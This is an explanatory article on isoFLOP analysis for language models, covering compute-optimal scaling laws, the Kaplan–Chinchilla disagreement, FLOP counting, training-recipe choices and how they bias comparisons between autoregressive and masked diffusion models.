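# IsoFLOP analysis for comparing training objectives, and how far its efficiency frontiers can be extrapolated

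## Compute budgets, scaling laws and training objectives

An isoFLOP analysis is a method for finding how large a neural network should be, and how much data it should train on, for a fixed amount of computation. "Iso" means equal, and a FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Researchers choose a few compute budgets, train models of many sizes at each budget, and measure how well each model performs at the end of training. They call the best model at each budget compute-optimal, and the curve through the best results the efficiency frontier.

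Researchers at DeepMind used IsoFLOP analysis in 2022 to choose the size of the language model Chinchilla. Other groups have since used it to compare training objectives, the quantities that training tries to minimise. Some have compared autoregressive models, which produce text one piece after another, with diffusion models, which can fill in several pieces at once. Diffusion models need more compute to reach the same quality. Nie and colleagues (2025) estimated that they need about 16 times as much. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, obtained figures from 3.0 to 17.8 times, depending on how they built and scored the diffusion model.

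### Parameters, tokens and FLOPs

A language model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes during training. The models discussed here are transformers, a network design in which most of the computation consists of multiplying lists of numbers by large matrices of parameters.

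The total training compute C follows from N and D by a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6ND

How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the 6 in the training compute estimate 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, by counting the operations in matrix multiplications. In the forward pass, each parameter multiplies one incoming number per token and the product is added to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter per token. The backward pass computes how a small change in each parameter would change the model's error. For every matrix, it requires two more multiplications of the same size, one to calculate the adjustment for the matrix's own parameters and one to calculate the signal that the preceding layer needs for its adjustments. These add four operations per parameter per token, for a total of six. EleutherAI's *transformer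 math* gives the same split, with 2ND for the forward pass and 4ND for the backward pass.

With a budget of 6×10^18 FLOPs, a model of 170 million parameters can train on about 5.9 billion tokens, and a model twice as large can train on half as many.

The rule leaves out the compute used by attention, the step in which a transformer relates the tokens of a passage to one another. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) omitted it because it is small when the network is wide and the passage short. According to *How To Scale Your Model*, attention takes as much compute as the matrix multiplications only when the passage is eight times as long as the network is wide, or about 64,000 tokens at a width of 8,000. Small models are narrow, so the omission matters more for them. Wang and colleagues therefore count attention in full. In their 170-million-parameter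 models, it takes 12.7% of the training FLOPs under the autoregressive objective and 22.6% under masked diffusion. Studies also differ on which parameters they count in N. Kaplan and colleagues exclude the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, while the Chinchilla researchers include them.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, Grok 4's, used about 5×10^26 FLOPs. Wang and colleagues fitted their curves to runs of at most 10^20 FLOPs, five million times smaller. IsoFLOP experiments are practical because they are small, so applying their results to large models requires extrapolation.

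### Loss and power laws

The usual measure of a language model's quality is the negative log-likelihood (NLL). The model assigns a probability p to each token of a real text, and its loss on that token is −ln p, measured in nats. A token with a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a token with a probability of one in ten gives 2.30. The NLL is the average loss over many tokens. An NLL of 2.84 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 17 equally likely tokens each time.

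Kaplan and colleagues found that this loss falls with compute along a power law, a relation of the form

L = a · C^(−α)

where a and α are constants. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log a − α log C, which is the equation of a straight line. On ordinary axes a power law drops steeply and then seems to level off; on axes where each step multiplies the value by ten, it is a straight line with slope −α. Their estimate of α, for models of the best size at each budget, was about 0.050. Ten times the compute then lowers the loss by 11%, and a thousand times lowers it by 29%.

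Extending the line through the measured points gives a predicted loss for a budget nobody has tried, but the line cannot stay straight indefinitely. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss, called the irreducible loss and written E. Kaplan and colleagues noted that their trends must flatten before reaching zero, although they saw no sign of this in the range they measured.

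### Two ways to train on one sentence

If each word in "The cat sat on the mat" is one token, an autoregressive model learns to predict each word from the words before it, such as "cat" from "The" and "sat" from "The cat". The product of the six probabilities is the probability of the whole sentence, so the average of −ln p over the six words is exactly the model's NLL. One pass through the network gives all six predictions, because no position can use anything to its right.

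A masked diffusion model learns to restore hidden words. Each training pass draws a number t at random between 0 and 1, then hides each token independently with probability t. With t at 0.5, the model might receive "The ___ sat ___ the ___" and assign probabilities to "cat", "on" and "mat", using the visible words on both sides. With t at 0.9, only "sat" might be visible. Only the hidden words count towards the loss. To generate text, the model starts from a row of blanks and can fill in several at once. Wang and colleagues cite openly available models of this kind that produce text about 2.5 times as fast as autoregressive models at comparable accuracy.

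Dividing each example's masked loss by t and averaging over many random maskings gives an upper bound on the NLL, not the NLL itself. This bound is called the ELBO, although strictly the evidence lower bound is its negative. Anyone comparing the two objectives therefore has to choose which number to use for the diffusion model, and the choice affects the size of the gap.

Masked diffusion is also a broader task than autoregressive training. Reading the six-word example sentence from left to right gives six prediction problems. Masking gives 192, because any of the six words can be the missing one, and any of the 32 subsets of the other five can be visible. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (von Rütte, Fluri et al., 2025) also describes the step from autoregressive training to masked diffusion as removing structure from the problem. This is a plausible reason why a diffusion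 model of the same size, trained on the same budget, ends with a higher loss, though the count alone does not determine how much higher.

### How to divide a compute budget

Since C is roughly 6ND, a fixed budget forces a choice between a large model that trains on little text and a small model that trains on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, asked which division gives the lowest loss. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into size:

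N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

With ten times the compute, the best model is 5.4 times as large and trains on 1.9 times as many tokens. With a hundred times the compute, the factors are 29 and 3.5. Developers roughly followed this pattern. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind revisited how to divide a compute budget between model size and training tokens, using more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the exponent relating optimal model size to compute in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. An exponent of 0.5 means that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so a hundred times the compute calls for ten times as many of each.

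Hoffmann and colleagues also compared the two rules at 10^21 FLOPs. The best size was 4.68 billion parameters under Kaplan's law and 2.86 billion under their own, so they trained one model close to each size, with the same depth-to-width ratio. The smaller model finished with the lower loss. They attribute the disagreement mainly to the learning-rate schedule used in the earlier runs. They later supported their rule by training Chinchilla, which outperformed Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and the same compute. Their rule soon became the standard reference for choosing a model's size. The diffusion studies modeled their experiments on the second of the three methods Hoffmann and colleagues used, the isoFLOP experiment.

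### Chinchilla's isoFLOP experiment

Hoffmann and colleagues fixed nine compute budgets, from 6×10^18 to 3×10^21 FLOPs, and trained models of many sizes at each, up to 16 billion parameters. They chose the number of training tokens for each model so that every run at a given budget used the same total compute. They set the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, to decay over exactly the length of the run. They kept only the final training loss, smoothed to remove jitter. No run repeated any data, so this loss was a fair estimate of the loss on new text.

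An isoFLOP curve plots final loss against model size at one compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues produced nine of these curves, extending the range of model sizes until each showed a clear minimum. They fitted a parabola to each curve to locate its minimum, then fitted a power law through the nine minima. This gave the exponent of 0.49, and when they repeated the fit on random subsets of the data, most of the estimates fell between 0.46 and 0.53. They also repeated the experiment with four budgets on two other datasets and got 0.50 on C4, which consists of web pages, and 0.53 on computer code from GitHub.

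The valley has a simple cause. Hoffmann and colleagues describe the loss as a sum of three terms:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. The third is the penalty for stopping after a limited number of tokens, and it shrinks with more data. Along an isoFLOP curve D equals C/(6N), so every increase in N reduces the second term and raises the third. Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Putting those values into the formula for a budget of 6×10^18 FLOPs gives the following:

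| Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 50 billion | 1.34 | 0.41 | 3.44 |
| 200 million | 5 billion | 0.61 | 0.79 | 3.09 |
| 2 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.28 | 1.51 | 3.48 |

The smallest model is trained on a lot of text but has too few parameters to make full use of it, while the largest is trained on too little text to use its capacity. These losses are only illustrative, because the formula fits runs below 10^21 FLOPs less closely than larger ones, but the shape of the curve does not depend on the exact constants. Near the minimum, a change in model size reduces one penalty by about as much as it increases the other, so a model somewhat larger or smaller than the optimum has only slightly higher loss.

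Suppose a model learns less from each token under one training objective than under another, so that B in the formula is larger but the other constants are the same. The data penalty then weighs more heavily, and the minimum moves towards smaller models trained on more tokens. Two objectives can therefore have different optimal model sizes at the same compute budget.

### Why a comparison at one model size misleads

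Wang and colleagues' measurements at 6×10^18 FLOPs include such a case. They trained autoregressive and masked diffusion models on the same data and took the model sizes from the same list. The table shows the five shared sizes near the two minima. For the diffusion models, it gives an exact likelihood, calculated for the order in which the model would fill in the masked tokens.

| Parameters | Autoregressive NLL | Masked diffusion NLL | Difference |
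|---|---|---|---|
| 66 million | 2.878 | **3.336** | 0.457 |
| 113 million | 2.851 | 3.376 | 0.525 |
| 170 million | **2.837** | 3.441 | 0.604 |
| 231 million | 2.837 | 3.506 | 0.669 |
| 336 million | 2.856 | 3.622 | 0.766 |

The best autoregressive model has 170 million parameters and the best masked diffusion model has 66 million. All ten models used the same compute, but the difference between the objectives ranges from 0.46 to 0.77 nats depending on the size at which they are compared. At 170 million parameters, the autoregressive model is at its best and the diffusion model is well above its optimal size. At 66 million, the diffusion model is at its best and the autoregressive model is well below its optimal size. Comparing each objective at its best size gives a difference of 0.50 nats, which is the one that applies to a developer who has this budget and can choose the model size. The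 ELBO shows the same pattern, with differences of 0.50 nats at 66 million parameters, 0.61 at 170 million and 0.54 between the two minima.

Loss falls so slowly with compute that an error of even a tenth of a nat leads to a large error in estimated compute. The diffusion model with 170 million parameters has a loss 3.2% above that of the diffusion model with 66 million. On the power law that Wang and colleagues fitted to masked diffusion, whose exponent is about 0.066, making up 3.2% takes 1.6 times the compute. Comparing the two objectives at 170 million parameters would therefore inflate the apparent compute requirement of diffusion by that factor, purely because of the model size chosen.

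A fixed correction to model size would not solve the problem, because the two optimal sizes grow at different rates with compute. In the same experiment, the best sizes at 10^19 FLOPs were 231 million parameters for the autoregressive model and 142 million for masked diffusion. At 3×10^19 both were 472 million, and at 6×10^19 the diffusion optimum was larger, at 666 million against 472 million. The exact crossing point means little, because these are the best of a limited list of sizes, from single runs on rather flat curves. The direction agrees with von Rütte and colleagues, who found that optimal model size grows faster with compute for every type of diffusion they tested than in published autoregressive scaling laws.

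Optimal model sizes differ between studies. In *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied a model that works with continuous noise instead of hidden tokens, over the same range of budgets. Its compute-optimal version had 3.4 times fewer parameters than the autoregressive one and 1.8 times fewer than the masked diffusion one. These figures imply that the masked diffusion optimum was about 1.9 times smaller than the autoregressive one, compared with 2.6 times at Wang and colleagues' smallest budget. The ratio evidently depends on the network design and the budget as well as the objective, so each study has to measure it.

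Comparisons between finished models can also mix the effect of the training objective with that of model size. LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, used 1.1×10^23 FLOPs to train on 2.3 trillion tokens. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the minima of its own isoFLOP curves and estimates that the best use of that budget would have been a model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. If the estimate is right, a comparison between LLaDA and an autoregressive model of 8 billion parameters reflects the developers' choice of size as well as the training objective.

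An isoFLOP comparison avoids this by searching for the best model size separately for each objective at each compute budget. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) fits one power law to each method's compute-optimal loss and another to its compute-optimal size, with the autoregressive model as the reference. Researchers can then pick a loss, use each objective's frontier to find the compute needed to reach it, and divide one amount by the other. This ratio is called the compute multiple, and Nie and colleagues' figure of 16 is an example.

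## Designing the training runs

An isoFLOP comparison uses a few dozen final losses per objective to estimate the compute multiple, so a systematic error in those runs biases the estimate. Most known errors affect small models more than large ones. They therefore change the slope of the efficiency frontier as well as its height, and their effect grows when researchers extrapolate the frontier to larger budgets.

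### Choosing the budgets

Hoffmann and colleagues used nine compute budgets spanning a factor of 500. Wang and colleagues used five spanning a factor of 17, from 6×10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, used twelve, each double the one before, from 1.25×10^16 to 2.6×10^19 FLOPs.

When fitting a straight line, widening the range of budgets helps more than adding budgets. The error in the slope is inversely proportional to the spread of the points along the logarithmic axis, but only to the square root of their number. If the noise is the same at every budget, the Chinchilla design estimates the exponent about 2.5 times as precisely as the five-budget design. Using ten budgets within the five-budget design's narrower range would improve precision by a factor of only about 1.4.

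A wide range of compute budgets has drawbacks at both ends. If each budget is twice the previous one, the largest takes about half of the total compute. The smallest requires tiny models, whose losses depend heavily on details of the training recipe. The frontier may also bend. When Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the first, middle and last thirds of their frontier points, the lines gave different predictions. A narrow range would have hidden that bend, because a short piece of a curve looks straight.

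Two frontiers must also cover overlapping ranges of loss to be compared at the same loss. Wang and colleagues gave both objectives the same five budgets. Below 6×10^19 FLOPs, most of their diffusion models had a higher loss than any compute-optimal autoregressive model they measured. Adding a few autoregressive budgets below 6×10^18 FLOPs would have filled this gap with little extra compute, but would have meant relying on very small models.

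### Choosing the model sizes

Each isoFLOP curve needs enough model sizes to show both sides of its minimum. A parabola has three coefficients, so it can pass exactly through the results from three sizes, which would hide a noisy run or a poor fit. Wang and colleagues trained seven to ten sizes at each budget.

Porian and colleagues used a set of 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters, each about 1.4 times as large as the last. In their experiment with separate runs for each compute budget, they trained the seven sizes that gave between 1 and 100 training tokens per parameter. At a fixed budget this ratio falls with the square of model size, so a hundredfold range in the ratio corresponds to a tenfold range in size. A wider range of sizes is more likely to contain the one with the lowest loss, but a parabola fits the loss curve well only near its minimum, and a badly centred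 set of sizes biases the estimate of where that minimum is.

Two objectives with different optimal model sizes need different sets of sizes to train. At 6×10^18 FLOPs, Wang and colleagues trained autoregressive models with 66 million to 629 million parameters and masked diffusion models with 34 million to 336 million. The best diffusion model had 66 million parameters, the smallest size in the autoregressive set, so using that set for both objectives would have left the diffusion curve with no points to the left of its minimum.

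The models should also differ only in size. Porian and colleagues kept the ratio of width to number of layers between 32 and 64. Kaplan and colleagues had found that models of the same size perform about equally well over a range of such ratios, so small departures do little harm. Switching from deep, narrow models to shallow, wide ones as size increases could still put a bump in the curve.

### Counting the FLOPs

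The compute count determines how long each run lasts. If it is too low for some models, they train past the budget and reach a lower loss than they would have within it.

Wang and colleagues replace 6ND with a full count for each training passage. Let n be the length of the passage in tokens, d the width of the network, ℓ the number of layers, V the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and P the number of parameters excluding the embedding and output layers. The counts are:

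Autoregressive: 6Pn + 6dℓn(n+1) + 6dVn

Masked diffusion: 6Pn + 12dℓn² + 6dVn

The term 6Pn applies the familiar rule to the layers, and 6dVn applies it to the output layer, a d × V matrix that turns the network's result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

The middle term is the compute used by attention. For each pair of positions, every layer computes a score and uses it to mix information from one position into the other. These two steps take 4d operations in the forward pass and 8d in the backward pass, or 12d in all. An autoregressive model pairs each position only with itself and earlier ones, which gives n(n+1)/2 pairs. A masked diffusion model pairs each position with all n positions, which gives n² pairs and nearly twice the attention compute.

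For the 170-million-parameter model, n is 2,048, d is 768 and ℓ is 18. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens reproduces the attention shares that Wang and colleagues report. Dividing the formulas by n gives the cost per token:

| | Autoregressive | Masked diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Layers (billion FLOPs per token) | 1.020 | 1.020 |
| Attention | 0.170 | 0.340 |
| Output layer | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1.337 | 1.507 |
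| Tokens for 6×10^18 FLOPs | 4.49 billion | 3.98 billion |

Under the 6ND rule, each model would train on 5.88 billion tokens. This would actually take 7.9×10^18 FLOPs for the autoregressive model and 8.9×10^18 for the diffusion model. Both would exceed the nominal budget, and the diffusion model would receive 13% more compute than the autoregressive model. The same calculation gives the diffusion model 17% more compute at 19 million parameters and 6% more at 1.2 billion, so the 6ND rule favours diffusion most in the smallest models.

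The simple 6PD rule also distorts the shape of each isoFLOP curve. The full cost of an autoregressive model is about twice 6PD at 19 million parameters, 1.3 times at 170 million and 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. The rule therefore gives small models far too many tokens, which lowers the loss on the left side of the curve and moves the minimum towards smaller sizes. This shift is largest at low budgets, so the optimal size appears to grow faster with compute than it does.

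Hoffmann and colleagues made a similar check and found that their full FLOP count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The two counts agree largely because N here includes the embedding parameters. These are as numerous as the output layer's parameters, so 6ND accounts for the output layer's compute. The rule is much more reliable with total parameters than with non-embedding parameters.

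A large vocabulary makes the omission worse. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* counts attention but leaves out the output layer, despite a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. For its smallest model, 512 wide with eight layers, the formulas above give about 250 million FLOPs per token without the output layer and another 400 million for the output layer. The omission could explain part of the study's finding that optimal size grows faster in diffusion models, with an exponent of 0.566 for masked diffusion. The AI company DeepSeek counted compute the same way for autoregressive models, so its exponent of 0.524 is a closer comparison than Chinchilla's 0.49.

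### The learning-rate schedule

Training usually starts with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises from near zero to its peak. In most recipes it then decays, often along half a cosine wave. A high rate makes fast progress but keeps the parameters jumping around good values, and lowering the rate lets them settle.

Hoffmann and colleagues matched the learning-rate decay to the length of each run. They tested schedules between 1 and 5 times as long as the run and found clearly higher losses when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run. With their tenfold decay, the learning rate is still at 55% of its peak when a run stops halfway through its schedule. Matching the decay means that a model size that appears at four budgets needs four separate runs.

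Holding the learning rate constant after warm-up takes less compute than matching a cosine schedule to each run, because the midpoint of a long run is then equivalent to the end of a run half as long. Each model size needs only one run, and researchers record its loss whenever its compute passes one of the budgets. Porian and colleagues used 1.54×10^20 FLOPs for an experiment of this kind and 2.99×10^20 for one with matched cosine schedules. The saving is only about a factor of two because their budgets double each time, so the separate runs at all the smaller budgets together use about as much compute as the largest run.

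Skipping the decay raises the loss. To measure this effect, von Rütte and colleagues trained diffusion models of 25 million and 85 million parameters both at a constant learning rate and with annealing, which decays the rate to zero over the last 20% of training. Annealing lowered the loss by 2.45%, with a 99% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.138 percentage points, and did not change the best batch size or learning rate. A fixed percentage reduction lowers the whole frontier on logarithmic axes without changing its slope, so they fitted their scaling laws without annealing. The figure also held for their models of 3 billion and 10 billion parameters, though they had no separate constant-rate runs for these and estimated the unannealed loss by extending each curve from the point where annealing began.

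In autoregressive models, by contrast, Porian and colleagues found that the benefit of cosine decay grew with compute, and the frontier seemed to fall faster with decay than without it. This is possibly because they ran the test before tuning the batch size, when the best models at their smallest budgets made only a few hundred updates. Von Rütte and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each batch size. Neither group measured the effect of decay on both objectives under one recipe, so it remains an assumption that decay shifts both frontiers by the same constant amount, which would cancel when they are compared.

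Learning rate decay has little effect on the best model size, changing the size exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57 in Porian and colleagues' experiments. A constant learning rate is therefore good enough for choosing model size. But decay matters a great deal for compute multiples, because they depend on the height of the frontier. On von Rütte and colleagues' masked diffusion frontier, whose exponent is about 0.050, the 2.45% reduction in loss from decay is equivalent to using 1.65 times the compute. Comparing autoregressive models trained with decay to diffusion models trained without it would inflate the multiple by roughly that factor.

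### Batch size and fair tuning

The batch size is the amount of text a model processes between weight updates. For a given number of tokens, larger batches mean fewer updates, each based on a less noisy estimate of the gradient. The best learning rate changes with the batch size, so researchers have to tune the two together.

Wang and colleagues trained every model with batches of 524,288 tokens and a peak learning rate of 4×10^−4. They took this recipe largely from Nie and colleagues so that their results would be comparable with the earlier figure of 16. A shared recipe is simple and prevents researchers from tuning their favourite method harder than its rival, but it can still favour the objective it suits. By the full FLOP count, the best autoregressive model at 6×10^18 FLOPs makes about 8,600 updates and sees 26 tokens per parameter, while the best masked diffusion model makes about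 17,000 updates and sees 135 tokens per parameter. There is no particular reason to expect the same settings to be best for both, and Wang and colleagues list the shared settings among the study's limitations.

Von Rütte and colleagues' diffusion results suggest that a fixed batch size is right for only one length of training. Their best batch size grew with the number of training tokens to the power 0.82, and the best learning rate grew with batch size to the power 0.34. With ten times the data, the best batch is therefore 6.6 times as large and the best learning rate 1.9 times as high. This growth had not levelled off even at a million tokens per batch, about the point where other researchers have reported that larger batches stop helping autoregressive models. Diffusion and autoregressive models may therefore need different batch sizes at large budgets.

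Tuning every run separately would take too much compute, so researchers tune small models and carry the settings over to larger ones. Porian and colleagues searched over batch sizes and learning rates for models of 5 million to 108 million parameters, fitted a power law to the best values, and checked its predictions on models of 220 million and 901 million parameters. Von Rütte and colleagues used CompleteP, which scales a network's initial values and learning rates so that the best base learning rate stays the same as the network gets wider and deeper. They tuned the base rate on models of 25 million and 50 million parameters, and afterwards had to adjust it only for batch size.

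The search itself can introduce a bias. AdamW, the optimiser used in many of these experiments, keeps a running average of recent squared gradients, and a setting called β₂ controls how far back the average reaches. Porian and colleagues first left β₂ at 0.95 and got poor results with small batches, whose gradients are noisier and need a longer average. Raising β₂ to 0.99 or 0.999 solved the problem. Keeping it at 0.95 would have made small batches look worse than they are.

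They also tuned every model at 20 tokens per parameter, close to the Chinchilla optimum. Their analysis suggests that this had little effect on the scaling law. It could matter more in a comparison of objectives, because at Wang and colleagues' smallest budget that ratio is close to the autoregressive optimum but far from the diffusion optimum. Tuning each objective near its own best ratio, with the same number of trials, would avoid the problem.

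Poor tuning makes the frontier too high at small compute budgets, and therefore too steep. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, shortening the warm-up and tuning the other settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at small budgets but made little difference at large ones. Only the tuned frontier followed a smooth curve that predicted larger runs well, and a single 901-million-parameter model trained with 8×10^19 FLOPs matched its trend.

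If a training recipe suits autoregressive models better, it will hurt diffusion models' results most at small budgets, and the gap will seem to close as compute grows. Wang and colleagues' masked diffusion frontier is slightly steeper than their autoregressive one, with exponents of about 0.066 and 0.062, but their design cannot separate the effect of the objective from that of the recipe.

### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

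The dispute over how fast optimal model size grows with compute shows how much these details can matter. Kaplan and colleagues first obtained an exponent of 0.88, then corrected for batch size to get their published 0.73. Chinchilla found about 0.50. Porian and colleagues reproduced the 0.88 figure and then changed one part of the experiment at a time, using more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text, OpenWebText2 and RefinedWeb.

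| Experiment | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.864 | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Warm-up shortened | 0.603 | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Cosine decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Batch size, learning rate and β₂ tuned, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

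The last column gives the range of the optimal ratio across all budgets. The ratio varies almost two-hundredfold under Kaplan's method but is nearly constant after the corrections, as Chinchilla's rule requires.

Kaplan and colleagues excluded embedding parameters from their model sizes. This also excluded the output layer, probably because the two shared one matrix. Looking up a token in that matrix takes almost no compute, but the output layer multiplies by the whole matrix. Omitting the output layer led them to underestimate compute by roughly 10% in the larger models and 90% in the smallest.

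"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" used a warm-up of about 1.57 billion tokens for every model. At the smallest budget in the reproduction, a model with 5 million parameters trains on only about 0.4 billion tokens by the 6ND rule, so training ends before the learning rate peaks. Small budgets therefore favour small models, which can train on enough tokens to complete the warm-up. The optimal size then rises quickly once budgets are large enough for larger models to complete it too. Porian and colleagues set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of parameters, which reduced the exponent relating optimal model size to compute by about 0.10.

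Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the learning-rate decay, but it mattered little. Kaplan's schedule was so long that the best models at these budgets finished with less than 1.5% of the decay completed, so they had in effect trained at a constant rate. The tuned experiment recovered the Chinchilla exponent with a constant rate too.

The size of each step in the table depends partly on the order of the corrections, so it does not measure exactly how much each factor contributed. A reverse test supports the overall account. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but restored the long warm-up and the incomplete compute count, the exponent rose to 0.717, close to Kaplan's corrected 0.73.

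Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. If networks keep the same proportions as they grow, the parameters in their layers increase with the cube of the width, while the embedding parameters increase only with the width itself. The total is then

N_total = N + ωN^(1/3)

where N counts non-embedding parameters and ω is a constant, about 47,500 for the Chinchilla models. At about 10 million non-embedding parameters, the embeddings make up half of the total. In models of many billions they hardly count.

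Pearce and Song put this relation into Chinchilla's loss formula, simulated 20 models from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, the range Kaplan and colleagues had studied, and fitted a power law to non-embedding parameters and compute. The exponent was 0.74 with Chinchilla's published constants and 0.78 with constants that Epoch AI had re-estimated, although the same formulas give 0.46 and 0.51 for total parameters. The true relation for non-embedding parameters is a curve on log-log axes. With Epoch AI's constants, its slope is about 0.76 for extremely small models and 0.51 for very large ones, so a straight line fitted to the lower part is close to Kaplan's rule.

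In a test on five real models of 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters, counting total parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, while counting only non-embedding parameters gave 0.74 from the same runs. Other changes had smaller effects. Using a single learning rate for all models gave 0.58, and using the best rate for each gave 0.49. Adding cosine decay gave 0.46 with one schedule per model size and 0.49 with six.

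Both groups found that parameter counting and tuning matter and that decay barely does, but they differ over how much of the disagreement counting explains. Pearce and Song consider it the primary cause, while in Porian and colleagues' sequence it accounts for a little under half of the drop. This is partly because Pearce and Song set out to explain 0.73, while Porian and colleagues began near 0.88. Porian and colleagues also used about a thousand times as much compute and tested the warm-up, which Pearce and Song did not. Porian and colleagues' fuller account is the better guide to designing a sweep.

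All of these distortions shrink as models grow. The output layer uses a smaller share of the compute, a fixed warm-up takes up less of the run, and the loss becomes less sensitive to tuning. A group with a large compute budget can avoid much of the distortion by training larger models. The diffusion comparisons use small models, so their results depend on getting these details right.

### Data

Both objectives should train on the same text, with the same tokenizer and sequence length. The dataset also has to be large enough that no run repeats any of it. Hoffmann and colleagues found similar scaling exponents on different datasets and expected this to hold as long as no model trained on the same text twice.

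At a fixed compute budget, the smallest models process the most tokens, so they are the first to run out of new text and start repeating data. This repetition raises their losses and moves the minimum of the isoFLOP curve towards larger models. DeepSeek reported an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2, which has only about 30 billion tokens, and attributed this value to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues obtained 0.518 on the same dataset with almost no repetition and suspect that DeepSeek's runs had repeated data. Repetition also affects diffusion and autoregressive models differently, so it would change the comparison between them.

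Wang and colleagues had more than enough data for their autoregressive and masked diffusion runs. They trained on SlimPajama, which contains 627 billion tokens. By their formulas, the longest of these runs, a diffusion model with 142 million parameters trained at 10^20 FLOPs, used about 78 billion tokens.

Researchers also need to choose which text to measure the loss on. Hoffmann and colleagues used the smoothed training loss. Wang and colleagues could not do this for their diffusion models, because they trained them on a version of the loss without the 1/t weighting. Dropping the weighting makes training steadier, but the loss no longer bounds the NLL. They therefore scored every model on the same validation set of 49,152 passages, about 100 million tokens.

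### Random seeds

The random seed sets a model's initial parameters and other chance elements of training, so two runs with different seeds end at slightly different losses. Repeating every run would measure this noise but multiply the compute needed. Training more model sizes is often a better use of compute, because loss should vary smoothly with size, so a noisy result can be spotted by comparing it with its neighbours. The extra sizes also help locate the minimum. A few repeats near the minimum would then show how much of the scatter is due to chance.

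Wang and colleagues used a single seed throughout. At 3×10^19 FLOPs, their autoregressive models with 472, 666 and 944 million parameters had losses of 2.550, 2.565 and 2.551 nats. At a fixed compute budget, loss should fall smoothly to a minimum and then rise as model size increases, but here the middle model has the highest loss. Its loss is about 0.014 nats worse than expected from its neighbours, a difference equivalent to roughly 9% of the compute on the autoregressive frontier. The cause could be the seed or the proportions of that network, which can't be distinguished with only one run.

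Noise of this size can easily change which model appears best at a budget. It matters much less for a compute multiple of 3 or 13, especially since fitting a parabola to seven or more points averages out some of the noise. It is important for small differences, such as a claim that one architecture needs 10% less compute than another.

To account for noise in their final estimates, Porian and colleagues added random errors of a realistic size to the measured losses, found the minimum again, and repeated this many times. They used the spread of the results as the uncertainty in the best size at each budget, and in the power-law fit they gave less weight to budgets with less certain minima. Other groups can do the same with a single run per size if they have an independent estimate of the noise.

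### What a sweep costs

The largest budget accounts for a large share of the total compute. Wang and colleagues' main autoregressive grid has seven model sizes at each of five budgets and uses about 1.4×10^21 FLOPs in total. The seven runs at 10^20 FLOPs use almost half of that. Three further runs at 3×10^20 FLOPs, which test the extrapolation, add 0.9×10^21.

Tuning takes little compute by comparison. Porian and colleagues used 2.04×10^20 FLOPs to search for batch sizes and learning rates, about as much as two runs at Wang and colleagues' largest budget. They later concluded that they could have found similar settings with 1.44×10^19 FLOPs by using models of at most 57 million parameters. A separate search for each objective would therefore add little to the compute needed for a comparison on this scale.

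Wang and colleagues' whole study took 1,741 training runs and about 136,000 hours on B200s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip:

| Models | Runs | Training (GPU-hours) | Exact likelihood (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 43 | 1,507 | none |
| Masked diffusion | 80 | 2,393 | 8,384 |
| Block diffusion, four block sizes | 169 | 15,211 | 552 |
| Encoder-decoder block diffusion, four block sizes | 1,449 | 105,942 | 2,469 |

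Block diffusion models fill in text one short block at a time. The encoder-decoder versions divide their layers between processing the finished text and filling in the next block. Wang and colleagues tried many such divisions at each model size, which is why these versions account for 79% of the total GPU-hours. The autoregressive and masked diffusion models together took about 12,300 GPU-hours, or 9%.

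Scoring the masked diffusion models took 3.5 times as long as training them. To compute the exact likelihood, the model has to reveal a passage one token at a time and choose the next position after each step, while an autoregressive model scores the whole passage in one pass. The compute budget for such a comparison therefore needs to include evaluation as well as training.

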